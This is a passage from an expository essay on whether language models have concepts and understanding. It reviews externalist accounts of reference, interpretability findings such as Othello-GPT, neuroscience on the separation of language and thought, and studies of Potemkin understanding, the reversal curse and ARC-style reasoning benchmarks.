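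### Reference through a community

Mandelkern and Linzen's argument about Peano is one way to settle what a model's words refer to. They start from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. When English speakers say "water", they refer to H₂O and not to another chemical that looks and tastes the same, even if they could not tell the two apart. Mandelkern and Linzen say this is because H₂O is part of the word's history. A model could then use the word to refer to water too, as long as the model belongs to the community that uses the word.

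Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that the argument reaches its conclusion too quickly, because a word's history does not generally determine what it refers to. The argument also depends heavily on the proviso about belonging to a community. Some philosophers compare language models to libraries, which contain meaningful sentences but are not speakers.

Community and conceptual role could complement each other. The community would determine which liquid "water" refers to, while the model's internal states would determine how much it understands about that liquid. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) illustrate the difference with someone who reads French sentences aloud phonetically without knowing French. Whether the sentences mean anything when this person says them is a separate question from whether the person has beliefs and desires.

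### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz define understanding as grasping how things are connected, and divide it into three levels according to what is connected.

Understanding a concept involves recognizing the same thing in different forms. Researchers found a feature for eyes in a language model. The feature responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, the colon in the text face ":)", and lines of code that draw eyes.

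State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and updates those facts as things change. Othello-GPT, a small language model, learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello. A single move can flip many discs, so the list does not directly show who holds a square. Researchers could still use probes to read almost every square from the model's hidden states once they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". When they edited a disc in this internal record, the model chose moves that were legal only on the edited board. Researchers also kept a quarter of the possible games out of the model's training, and it still played legally in those games.

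Principled understanding connects many facts through one rule. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113, so that 55 + 71 = 126 gives 13. At first it memorised the training examples and failed on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly all new sums right. It had learned to treat numbers as angles on a circle of 113 steps, and to combine them with rules such as

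cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Going past 113 leads back to the start of the circle, which gives the remainder. The cosine curve is almost flat near its peak, so with only one circle, 12 and 14 score nearly as high as 13. The network therefore does the calculation at five speeds of rotation and adds up the scores, and only the correct answer scores highly at every speed.

These examples show what models can learn, but two of them come from tiny models with a single task. The world that people write about is open-ended, unlike Othello, which has 64 squares and simple rules. Othello-GPT also seems to use its record of the board less near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb work well enough when few moves remain.

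### Many mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz also stress that models run many mechanisms in parallel. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses one mechanism to estimate the sum at about 92 and others to work out the last digit, which together give 95. Some of a model's mechanisms apply a general rule, while others rely on memorised text or a crude association, and the output depends on their combined effect.

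Researchers found a circuit in a language model that correctly handles the logical form of an argument, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can outweigh it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument with an implausible conclusion, such as "some apples are institutions." Piantadosi and Hill note that people's beliefs also interfere with their logic. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the difference is that people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many facts. Models don't seem to prefer such principles, so a correct answer doesn't show whether a model used a concept or a shortcut.

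### Conditions for mental representation

Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from philosophical theories of mental representation and argue that language models satisfy each to a substantial degree.

| Condition | What it requires | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Internal states carry information about the world | Probes read the squares of Othello-GPT's board with error rates as low as 1.7% |
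| Causal power | These states affect what the system does | Editing the internal board changes the model's moves |
| Ordinary reasoning | The states interact roughly as beliefs do in everyday reasoning | GPT-4 judges what counts as a mop much as people do |
| Structure | Relations between the states match relations between the things they represent | Colour words in text-only models partly match how people see colours |
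| Selection | A process like evolution gave the states their function | Training keeps changes that reduce prediction errors |

The evidence about ordinary reasoning is the most mixed. In the mop experiment, GPT-4 read stories about an object that had the wrong shape or that somebody had made for another purpose. Like people, it gave more weight to the object's shape and use than to its original purpose. But Goldstein and Levinstein cite models that navigate a city well despite having incoherent internal maps of it, and models that fail simple variants of a well-known logic puzzle. They add that the conditions come in degrees and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of them.

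Their conclusion is limited to representation. Beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, but slightly rewording a question can change what a model does. They leave open whether models have such dispositions, though they see the long plans of recent coding agents as some evidence for them.

The condition on selection raises a difficulty that Goldstein and Levinstein do not fully resolve. They mention a theory on which a toad's visual states represent small, dark, moving objects, because responding to these helped toads catch flies. One could similarly argue that a feature in a language model represents the kind of text people write about bridges, rather than bridges themselves, because training rewarded only the prediction of text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that tracking the world can be a means of predicting text. This reply is convincing for Othello-GPT, where the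 legal moves depend on the board, but harder to assess for bridges, since nobody can list everything about them that affects how people write.

### When a useful statistic is a concept

The main objection to the prediction argument is that any successful predictor will contain variables that correlate with the causes of a text, whether or not it has concepts. The formula for the next word doesn't restrict what z stands for. In the bank example, z could stand for "texts that sound like a fishing magazine" instead of "texts about rivers" and give the same probabilities. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a similar worry about climate models. A researcher might decode the position of a jet stream from a model that has no variable for jet streams, but we wouldn't say that the model understands jet streams.

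Beckmann and Queloz answer that a representation must also play a causal role in the model's behaviour and help to explain its success. The edits to Othello-GPT's board meet this standard. Meeting it is not quite enough for a concept as defined here, because a variable for fishing magazines could also affect the next word and improve predictions. But in other texts, such as a court ruling about a polluted river, only the river variable would help. As the training text becomes more varied, such differences matter more often, and training more strongly favours a representation that works across many tasks. Where a distinction never helps to predict a word, training does not favour learning it. We should therefore expect a model's concepts to be good where people write a lot and in varied ways, and patchy elsewhere.

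Concepts and fluency may be separable in a trained model even if they come from the same training process. Nanda and colleagues' addition network learned both memorised answers and a general rule from a single objective. During training, the researchers could remove the components for the rule and measure how well the network did from memory, or remove everything else and test the rule by itself.

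## The view that language and thought are separate systems

A third group of researchers thinks that producing fluent language and thinking about what it describes are different abilities that depend on different parts of the human brain. On this view, a language model could master the first without having much of the second, and an AI system might need a separate part for each. The main evidence comes from brain scans and from people who have lost most of their language.

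In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) describe two opposite mistakes that people make when they treat language and thought as one ability. The first, which Bender and colleagues also warn about, is to overrate a chatbot's intelligence because its text is fluent. The second, made by critics, is to conclude from a model's poor reasoning that it must also be a poor model of language.

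### Formal and functional competence

Formal competence (getting the form of language right) and functional competence (using language to do things in the world) each have several components. The functional components are abilities that also work without language.

| Competence | Component | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Sounds | "Blick" could be an English word, but "bnick" could not |
| Formal | Word formation | "Obama-less-ness" follows the rules, but "Obama-ness-less" does not |
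| Formal | Word meaning and use | "She put the cup on the table" is complete, but "She put the cup" is not |
| Formal | Sentence structure | "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", not "is asleep" |
| Functional | Formal reasoning | "You're 15, you can't go to a bar" applies a rule to a case |
| Functional | World knowledge | "Not all birds can fly" |
| Functional | Situation tracking | After "Arthur doesn't own a dog", it is odd to add "The dog is brown" |
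| Functional | Social reasoning | "Water!" may be a thirsty person's plea or a hiker's warning about a stream |

Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words, and how they combine into the meaning of a sentence, as part of formal competence, but they count general knowledge about things, which a picture can also bring to mind, as part of functional competence. Concepts in the sense used here belong to functional competence, because operations other than reading and writing can use them.

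Formal and functional competence are hard to separate in practice. Some models handled the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" correctly but had trouble inferring that better syntax would mean better semantics. Mahowald and colleagues present this as a case of formal competence without functional competence. But one could equally say that these models had not learned what the construction means, which would be a failure of formal competence.

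Mahowald and colleagues argue that language models had largely mastered formal competence in English. One model, trained on roughly as much language as a child hears, scored 86 percent on a grammar test, compared with 89 percent for people. Models' functional competence was less consistent. GPT-4 made mistakes when multiplying large numbers, and small changes to a story could cause models to give wrong answers about what a character knew. Newer models do much better at such tasks, so these failures are now weak evidence for a lasting gap, and the case for separation depends more on evidence from the brain.

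### What the language network responds to

The language network is a set of connected areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left side of the brain. Their exact position varies from person to person, so researchers first locate them in each participant. The participant reads sentences and lists of made-up words in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Researchers select the spots that respond most strongly to sentences compared with made-up words, then measure how the same spots respond during other tasks.

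The language network responds when people read, hear or produce sentences. According to Mahowald and colleagues, it does not respond when people do arithmetic, reason logically, read computer code, listen to music or think about another person's beliefs. Logic, mathematics and code instead engage the multiple demand network, a group of brain areas active during many difficult tasks. They do so even when the problem is stated in words.

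The linguist Noam Chomsky made up "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as an example of a grammatical sentence that makes no sense. Kauf, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network*, scanned 21 people as they read sentences of this kind. The team replaced each noun, verb, adjective and adverb in ordinary twelve-word sentences with a random word of the same grammatical type. The language network responded about 97 percent as strongly to the nonsense as to the originals, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the original words appeared in reverse order, the response fell to about 67 percent, even though related words were still close together.

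The network thus seems to need grammatical structure but not plausible meaning. In a separate reading test, people were slower and less accurate with the nonsense sentences, so some other part of the brain presumably detects that they are odd. The 97 percent figure is an average over whole areas, so plausible and nonsensical sentences could still produce different patterns of activity within those areas.

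### Reasoning without language

People with global aphasia have lost most of their ability to produce and understand language, usually after a stroke. Some of them can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about causes. In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues (2021) tested two men with global aphasia, S.A. and P.R., using paired drawings of events, such as a police officer arresting a criminal and the criminal arresting the officer. The men judged whether each event was plausible. In a second task with the same drawings, they judged whether a sentence such as "the cop is arresting a criminal" matched the picture.

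| Task (guessing gives 50%) | S.A. | P.R. | Healthy people of similar age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the picture plausible? | 91.0% | 84.6% | 95.7% |
| Does the sentence match the picture? | 60.8% | 46.4% | 98.3% |

The men could therefore work out who was doing what to whom and compare it with what they knew about the world, but they could barely get the same information from a sentence. Task difficulty does not explain this, since healthy people found the sentences slightly easier.

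However, both men could still match nearly all of 66 written words to pictures, so they had lost grammar more completely than vocabulary. Ivanova and colleagues also found that the language network of healthy younger adults responded when they judged the drawings, though less than when they judged sentences, possibly because they silently described the drawings to themselves. A brain area can be active during a task that people can do without it, so evidence from brain damage is needed alongside scans.

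Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) extended this research to logic in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*. According to MIT's *Separating logic and language*, they showed that people with severe language impairments can do well on logical reasoning tasks, and that such reasoning does not engage the brain's language areas.

There is also evidence of the reverse pattern in people with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge about the world. They can still speak but may not know that pumpkins are typically orange, even when tested with pictures. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) argues from a double dissociation of this general kind that people use language mainly to share thoughts rather than to produce them.

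Mahowald and colleagues may not divide the two abilities in exactly the right place. People with semantic dementia also lose the meanings of many words, while their grammar stays fairly intact. S.A. and P.R. lost their grammar but kept many word meanings along with their knowledge of the world. Word meanings therefore seem more closely tied to concepts than to grammar.

### Exporting information from the language system

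If the language network does not judge whether a sentence is plausible, other parts of the brain must help people understand what they read. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) propose in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* that the language system exports information to these other parts. It first recognises the words and combines them into a representation of the sentence's meaning. This representation is fairly abstract, since it is similar for paraphrases and translations. But Casto and colleagues call it shallow, because it comes only from patterns in how people use language.

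Deep understanding requires a mental model of the situation. Someone who shallowly understands a sentence about a man transferring wet glue between two pieces of wood knows who moved what. Someone who understands it deeply might also work out whether he scraped the glue off with a knife or pressed the pieces together. Readers who process a sentence shallowly can even fail to notice that it makes no sense, as with "More people have been to Russia than I have," which sounds fine at first.

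The best evidence for exportation concerns how people think about other people's minds. An area near the back of the right side of the brain responds strongly when people read about what a character believes, but much less when they read a logically similar story about a photograph or other physical representation. The area also responds to silent films in which viewers have to work out what characters think, so it is not part of the language system, even though readers use it. Areas involved in physical reasoning likewise respond more to word problems about objects than to ones about social situations.

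The evidence for other areas is weaker. *Mind captioning* (2025) reports that descriptions of videos generated from brain activity identified the right video out of 100 almost half the time, even without data from the language network. This suggests that other areas represent structured events, but not that the language system sends information to them. *Animacy semantic network supports causal inferences about illness* (2025) comes closer to testing whether it does, because its participants read pairs of sentences. The language network responded more when the sentences had no causal connection than when one explained the other, so it probably does not make the causal inference itself.

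Casto and colleagues also cite studies that found no exportation, including one in which people understood descriptions of motion without activating the visual areas for motion. They suggest that exportation is more likely when a passage is long or matters to the person reading or hearing it, as when a doctor explains a new diagnosis to a patient. This is plausible, but it makes the proposal harder to refute, because a scan that shows no exportation might only mean that the person understood the passage shallowly. Casto and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed way to measure depth of understanding from behaviour.

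They consider early language models such as GPT-2 the clearest examples of systems with only shallow understanding. They write that the brain's language system does not really understand things and "only knows how people talk about them". They think the closest parallel to the whole brain is language models with added components, such as vision models, physics simulators and programs that prove logical statements. But they note that models trained only on text can develop specialised parts for language and for other kinds of thinking.

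On this account, finding the same hidden state for several wordings of a sentence would not show deep understanding, because the brain's language system also has representations that stay the same across wordings. Othello-GPT's internal board is closer to what Casto and colleagues mean by deep understanding, because it models a situation that changes with each move.

### Doubts about the separation

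Some neuroscientists deny that language has its own network. They point out that stories activate areas across much of the brain, and one group argues that the supposed language regions are an artefact of averaging. Casto and colleagues reply that exportation would produce this wide activity. On their account, language always passes through the core network before reaching the other areas, which also respond to pictures and other input without words. However, current methods cannot easily track the order in which information moves between areas.

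Others accept that the brain has language areas but think reasoning depends on them. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) report that people with more severe aphasia tend to do worse on complex reasoning tests. They argue that most patients with spared reasoning had lost mainly their grammar and still had some basic language. S.A. and P.R. fit this description. On a standard test of completing visual patterns, S.A. solved 53 of 60 problems, but P.R. solved only 36.

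The correlation could also arise because a stroke that destroys more of the language network is likely to damage more of the areas around it. A single person who reasons well despite severe aphasia is therefore stronger evidence than a correlation across a group. But such a person shows only that reasoning can survive without most of grammar, since he might still rely on words.

*Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* (2025) reports brain scans of native users of Japanese Sign Language in which reasoning puzzles activated some of the same left frontal areas as signed stories. The paper takes this to show that reasoning is closely tied to basic linguistic operations. Such overlap is hard to interpret because neighboring but separate areas for language and for difficult tasks can look like one area when researchers average over several people. In *Language Is a "Quite Useless"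 Tool*, Watumull (2024) objects to Fedorenko and colleagues on more theoretical grounds, arguing that language creates thoughts and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves.

*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (Leivada, Dentella and Murphy, 2023) points out that two abilities can be separate in adults without having developed separately. S.A. and P.R. had spoken English for more than forty years before their brain damage, so language may have helped build the knowledge they could later use without it. Mahowald and colleagues accept that language has such effects. Babies learn new categories more easily when they hear a name for them, and children who get access to language late also develop social reasoning late. These effects make the separate-systems view easier to reconcile with the idea that models learn concepts by predicting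 text, and Piantadosi has argued for both.

Leivada and colleagues also question whether brains and language models are similar enough to compare. Babies and animals can deal with objects and other individuals without language, so human language had existing systems to connect to. A model trained only on text has to learn everything from that text. The brain evidence therefore shows that a system can keep language and thought separate, but not whether a language model does.

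### Having a concept and reasoning about it

An early online debate about GPT-2 concerned a related distinction. One participant argued that GPT-2 had something like concepts. When asked what "decapitated" meant in a sentence about Indiana Jones entering a cave, it usually answered with some version of "cut off" or "killed", though it rarely mentioned a head. It could also express an idea in other words when a particular word was unavailable. This suggested that it had connected the word to a network of related ideas.

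A sceptic replied that having a belief that helps to predict the next word is different from being able to reason about that belief. Someone who can reason about a belief knows why she holds it and can use this knowledge to decide what to do. The sceptic thought GPT-2 could only remix what it had read and would need an additional component with a different design to form concepts and reason about them. Another participant gave an example of a GPT-2 sentence that supported recycling, denied that it helped the environment and then opposed it. The first two participants eventually agreed that they saw GPT-2's abilities similarly but were using the word "understand" differently.

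The distinction is useful because a concept might affect a model's next word without being available for checking or planning. The claim that reasoning requires an added component now looks weaker, because later models reason far better than GPT-2 even though most still use the same general type of network. Developers have changed how they train these models and have taught them to write out intermediate steps. Models could still have separate parts for reasoning, since such parts could develop during training.

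### Building separation in or letting it emerge

Mahowald and colleagues describe two ways a model can have separate parts for language and thought. In architectural modularity, engineers build the parts and connect them. In emergent modularity, a single network develops them during training.

A language model with a calculator is a simple case of architectural modularity. In a more ambitious design, the language model translates a question into code and a second program does the reasoning. For example, the language model translates "Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Carl's father" into two facts in a formal notation. The second program then applies the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother and concludes that Ann is Carl's grandmother. Engineers can inspect the facts and correct one without retraining the language model. Mahowald and colleagues report that modular systems can also learn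 from less data and handle unfamiliar cases better.

The weak point is the translation. If the language model mistakenly writes that Bob is Ann's father, even perfect logic will give the wrong answer. To translate sentences reliably, the language model must already represent who is related to whom, so it still does some of the work that the separate component was supposed to do.

Emergent modularity avoids this handover between programs. Engineers can encourage it with a mixture-of-experts design, which contains several smaller networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. But the design doesn't ensure that one expert will learn grammar and another will learn about the world. The experts might instead specialise in different languages or kinds of text, so researchers have to test a trained model to see how the work is divided among them.

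Mahowald and colleagues think that building separate components for language and thought into a model is perhaps the safest way to get humanlike language use. They concede that a system without separate components could in principle behave the same way. A built-in component is easier to inspect and control, but a model may not need one to reason well, so the choice depends on what engineers want.

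### LeCun's case for a separate world model

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for many years, also argues for a built-in component, but his reasons have more to do with learning and planning than with the brain's language network. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system centred on a world model, which predicts how a situation will change. If s is the current state of the world and a is a possible action, the world model f predicts the next state:

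s′ = f(s, a)

To plan, the system tries different sequences of actions in the world model and chooses the one whose predicted result best meets its goals. A robot could predict that pushing a cup further would make it fall, and stop before that happened, without putting any of this into words. LeCun wants the world model to predict abstract states and leave out details that are unpredictable or irrelevant, such as the exact shape of a splash.

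He argues that text is a poor source for such a model because people rarely write down what every child learns by watching and touching things. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through her eyes as the largest language models of early 2024 had taken in from text. The comparison shows how much experience text leaves out, but it exaggerates the difference in useful information. Most of what reaches the eyes barely changes from one moment to the next, and children born blind still learn many concepts.

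LeCun also argues that writing one token at a time lets errors build up. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer irreversibly off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer would remain correct only 37 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from them. Models that check their work can correct mistakes, so the calculation does not set a general limit on long answers.

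His argument about missing experience is more convincing, especially when applied to robots. Othello-GPT could work out the whole board from a list of moves, but a written description of a kitchen leaves out most of what a robot would need to know to cook in it.

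## Do models apply the concepts they can define?

If language models learn only how people use words, they should define concepts well but often fail to apply them. Researchers have tested this by asking models to define a concept and then use it in tasks.

### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and that exams may not work for language models. For example, a student who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get the definition wrong and make the same mistake in her own haikus. A teacher can therefore use a few questions to check whether a student understands haikus.

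They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S for which

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers every question in S correctly must therefore have the right interpretation. But a model whose interpretation lies outside F_h could answer all of S correctly and still get other questions wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the façades known as Potemkin villages.

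Their main example is from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. It correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to complete the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out", and it chose "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said they don't.

The full study covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models, all released by early 2025, first defined each concept. They then classified examples as true or false instances and generated new instances under constraints, for example a text about friendship that uses dialogue and the word "gravity". Finally, they edited examples to make them fit the concept or stop fitting it.

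The models gave correct definitions 94.2 percent of the time. The table shows how often they failed the other tasks after defining the concept correctly.

| Model | Classify (guessing gives 50%) | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
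| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Average | 27% | 40% | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification errors so that a score of 1 would mean guessing. The table undoes the doubling.

Mancoridis and colleagues also checked whether the models were consistent. Each model wrote an example or a counterexample of a concept, then judged in a separate query which it was. GPT-4o disagreed with itself 32 percent of the time, while o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, did so only about 1.5 percent of the time. But when o3-mini wrote new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answered them and graded its own answers, its grades were inconsistent with its answers 33 percent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues regard such disagreements as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also fail to detect its errors. However, a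 model could also disagree with itself because of an arithmetic slip or a badly worded question.

### Criticisms of the design

The study did not give the same tasks to people. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, while other people can give examples of a concept they can't define. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts would not make the mistakes they found. They also tried a stricter keystone, which models passed only if they defined the concept and classified several examples correctly. This improved later performance only modestly. Both points support their case, but neither shows how often people who give a good definition would fail these tasks.

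The post also criticises the material on psychological biases, which came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Experts often have to use judgement to decide whether a writer shows a particular bias, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements. The post overcorrects the error rates, because it halves all three columns when only the classification rates had been doubled. It still treats the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

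Another problem is that haikus, slant rhymes and several other literary concepts depend on sound, which tokens do not directly record. A model may write a bad haiku because it miscounts syllables, even if it can define a haiku. This does not explain the ABAB example, since GPT-4o recognized that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme. It seems to have had this information but not used it when choosing the word. The nearby line endings "frost" and "lost" may have made "soft" more likely.

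### Newer models

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the same idea to newer models, using the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84 to 89 percent of the ordinary puzzles.

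The team then gave the models five other tasks for each rule: writing a program for it, telling valid examples from invalid ones, making a new example, repairing a faulty one and working backwards from a finished grid. Gemini passed all five tasks for 58 percent of the rules, GPT-5.4 for about 47 percent and Claude for 38 percent. On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five tasks more than 8 percent of the time.

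Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model that passed each task 85 percent of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 44 percent of the time. Beger and colleagues therefore retested GPT-5.4 on 20 rules for which it had passed every task. It failed at least once in 25.5 percent of trials with five different tasks, and in 20.2 percent of trials with a single task repeated five times. Much of the failure in this test thus looks like ordinary unreliability, and a smaller part seems due to the variety of tasks.

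The pattern also differs from Potemkin understanding, because the models did worst at writing the program and best at working backwards. The comparison is uneven, since a program had to be right for hundreds of grids and a backwards answer for only one, but there is no sign here that these models define rules better than they use them.

Beger and colleagues also report that models contradict rules they have correctly written down. When a model's program was right and its answer to another task was wrong, the two agreed only 21 percent of the time. But a correct program will disagree with almost any wrong answer, so this figure is weak evidence of a special inconsistency. The team also ran most models at low reasoning effort, which may have lowered their scores.

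*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège et al., 2026) tests models on 1,600 similar puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as counting and being inside something. Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate of the openly available models tested, got 63 percent of the individual grids right. Qwen3-32B, a slightly larger model from the previous generation, got only 10.5 percent. Even Qwen3.5-27B solved all ten test grids for fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles, but that figure would be only about 1 percent if it had an independent 63 percent chance on every grid. The models therefore seem to have worked out some rules fully and others only in part.

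A correct grid can also come from the wrong rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares the rules people and models gave for such puzzles. Both sometimes reached the right answer with a rule the puzzle's designers had not intended. In these cases the models' rules mentioned objects less often than usual, but people's did not, which suggests the models were using different shortcuts from people.

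Models show a similar gap when they reason about other minds. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) finds that models can often recognise someone's mental state but fail to apply this knowledge, though the size of the gap depends on the model and the task. Part of the gap can be closed, so in some of these failures the model may have the relevant knowledge but not use it when answering the question.

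### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model that has learned "A is B" fails to produce "B is A". The researchers trained GPT-3 further on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each worded 30 ways. GPT-3 then produced the right name from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1 percent of the time. When it had learned a fact with the name first and was given the description, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name.

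"The Reversal Curse" reports a similar asymmetry in GPT-4's answers about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given one of these parents, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him when asked who her son is.

Training a model to predict the next token in "A is B" raises the probability of B given A, p(B | A). It doesn't directly train p(A | B), which the model calculates from a different text. GPT-4 can easily reverse "A is B" when the sentence is in its prompt, so the problem is not a failure to understand the relation. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from controlled experiments, in which training on both orders nearly removed the difference.

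Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry examined what happens inside a model when training fixes the problem in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026). They trained small models to fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence, which raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to between 17 and 100 percent, depending on the method and the facts. Accuracy fell back to zero if the model never had to predict A. The hidden states for a fact and its reverse remained far apart. The models seemed to have stored two separate facts, although the tests could have missed a more complicated link between them.

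Recent models have a much smaller gap between direct and reversed questions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. On facts it could complete in their original context, GPT-5 answered 82.9 percent of direct questions and 74 percent of reversed ones. When it reasoned before answering, the gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the models.

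Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have learned the connection in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. Models may instead have learned only one direction, which multiple choice lets them use. To answer which band first played at a certain club, a model can check where each band on the list first played. Reasoning could help in the same way, by producing candidates to check.

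In Beckmann and Queloz's three levels of understanding, the reversal curse concerns facts, not the concepts those facts connect. A model might have a good concept of a mother and still be unable to name a particular woman's son.

### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

Models also do better when the correct output is a probable piece of text, even when a fixed rule determines the answer. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4 had to decode messages in a simple cipher. It got 51 percent right when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 percent when the answer was an improbable sequence of words.

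*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), the source of this finding, also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on swapping articles such as "the" with a neighbouring word. Some versions turned a grammatical sentence into an ungrammatical one, and others did the reverse. Both models were most accurate when the output was grammatical, so output probability seems to matter more than input probability.

Bayes' rule offers one explanation:

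p(output | input) ∝ p(input | output) × p(output)

Suppose a model has partly decoded a word, and the evidence favours the correct, rare word over a common one by 9 to 1. If the common word is 100 times as likely to appear in text, the final odds of the rare word to the common one are 9 to 100, and the model gives the correct word a probability of only 8 percent. If the model had decoded the word with near certainty, the common word's higher frequency would hardly matter.

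This effect therefore shows that a model is filling gaps in its calculation with what people usually write. A model that does this can still have some grasp of the cipher, since GPT-4 could not have decoded 13 percent of the improbable messages by guessing likely sentences. These results are for 2023 models, and a newer model that writes out the decoding letter by letter should have fewer gaps to fill.

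### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers a stricter test of whether a model can apply what it can state. *CORE* (2025) describes GPT-4o failing to apply the rational root theorem. Under this theorem, if a fraction p/q in lowest terms is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, then p divides the constant term and q divides the leading coefficient. For example, 3/2 is a root of 2x − 3. GPT-4o stated the theorem correctly but misjudged a problem that swapped the numerator and the denominator.

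A reader might overlook such a mistake in a long, fluent proof, but a proof checker would catch it. Lean, a widely used checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. By late 2026, AI systems had solved open mathematical problems with machine-checked proofs.

A short proof that no fraction equals √2 illustrates what it takes to apply a concept in a new setting, because it uses a theorem about polynomials to answer a question that doesn't mention them. The number √2 is a root of x² − 2. By the rational root theorem, if a fraction p/q in lowest terms is a root, p must divide 2 and q must divide 1, so the only candidates are 1, −1, 2 and −2. Their squares are 1 and 4, so none is a root. Someone who swapped p and q would get the candidates 1, −1, 1/2 and −1/2 and reach the same conclusion, but the checker would reject the proof.

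An accepted proof therefore can't rest on a false rule that happens to give the right answer, as a correct grid in an ARC puzzle can. It also can't rely on a generous reader to supply the meaning, as the octopus's messages to A do in Bender and Koller's thought experiment. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem they wanted to solve. If the problem was open, the system could not have copied a finished proof, though it might have combined known arguments.

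Luck is also an implausible explanation, because a proof with 50 steps and 20 options at each step has about 10⁶⁵ possible versions. A checker can reject invalid steps, but it doesn't identify which valid steps lead towards the theorem. The system has to choose useful steps far more often than it would by chance, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it has learned only which words go together.

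A proof does not show how the system chose the steps. The system might use "divides" correctly in every proof without having anything like a person's idea of sharing things out equally. Experimenters can investigate this by suppressing a model's active concepts and measuring how much worse its multi-step reasoning gets. If a system combines a language model with a search program and a checker, its proofs are evidence more about the whole system than about the model. Success with divisibility is also weak evidence about concepts such as friendship, which have no formal definition for a checker to use.

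## Do models represent concepts independently of any one wording?

If a model has a concept of a cloud that is separate from language, it should use much the same internal representation for "cloud" and the French "nuage". Translation is a convenient test because the two words mean nearly the same thing but look nothing alike.

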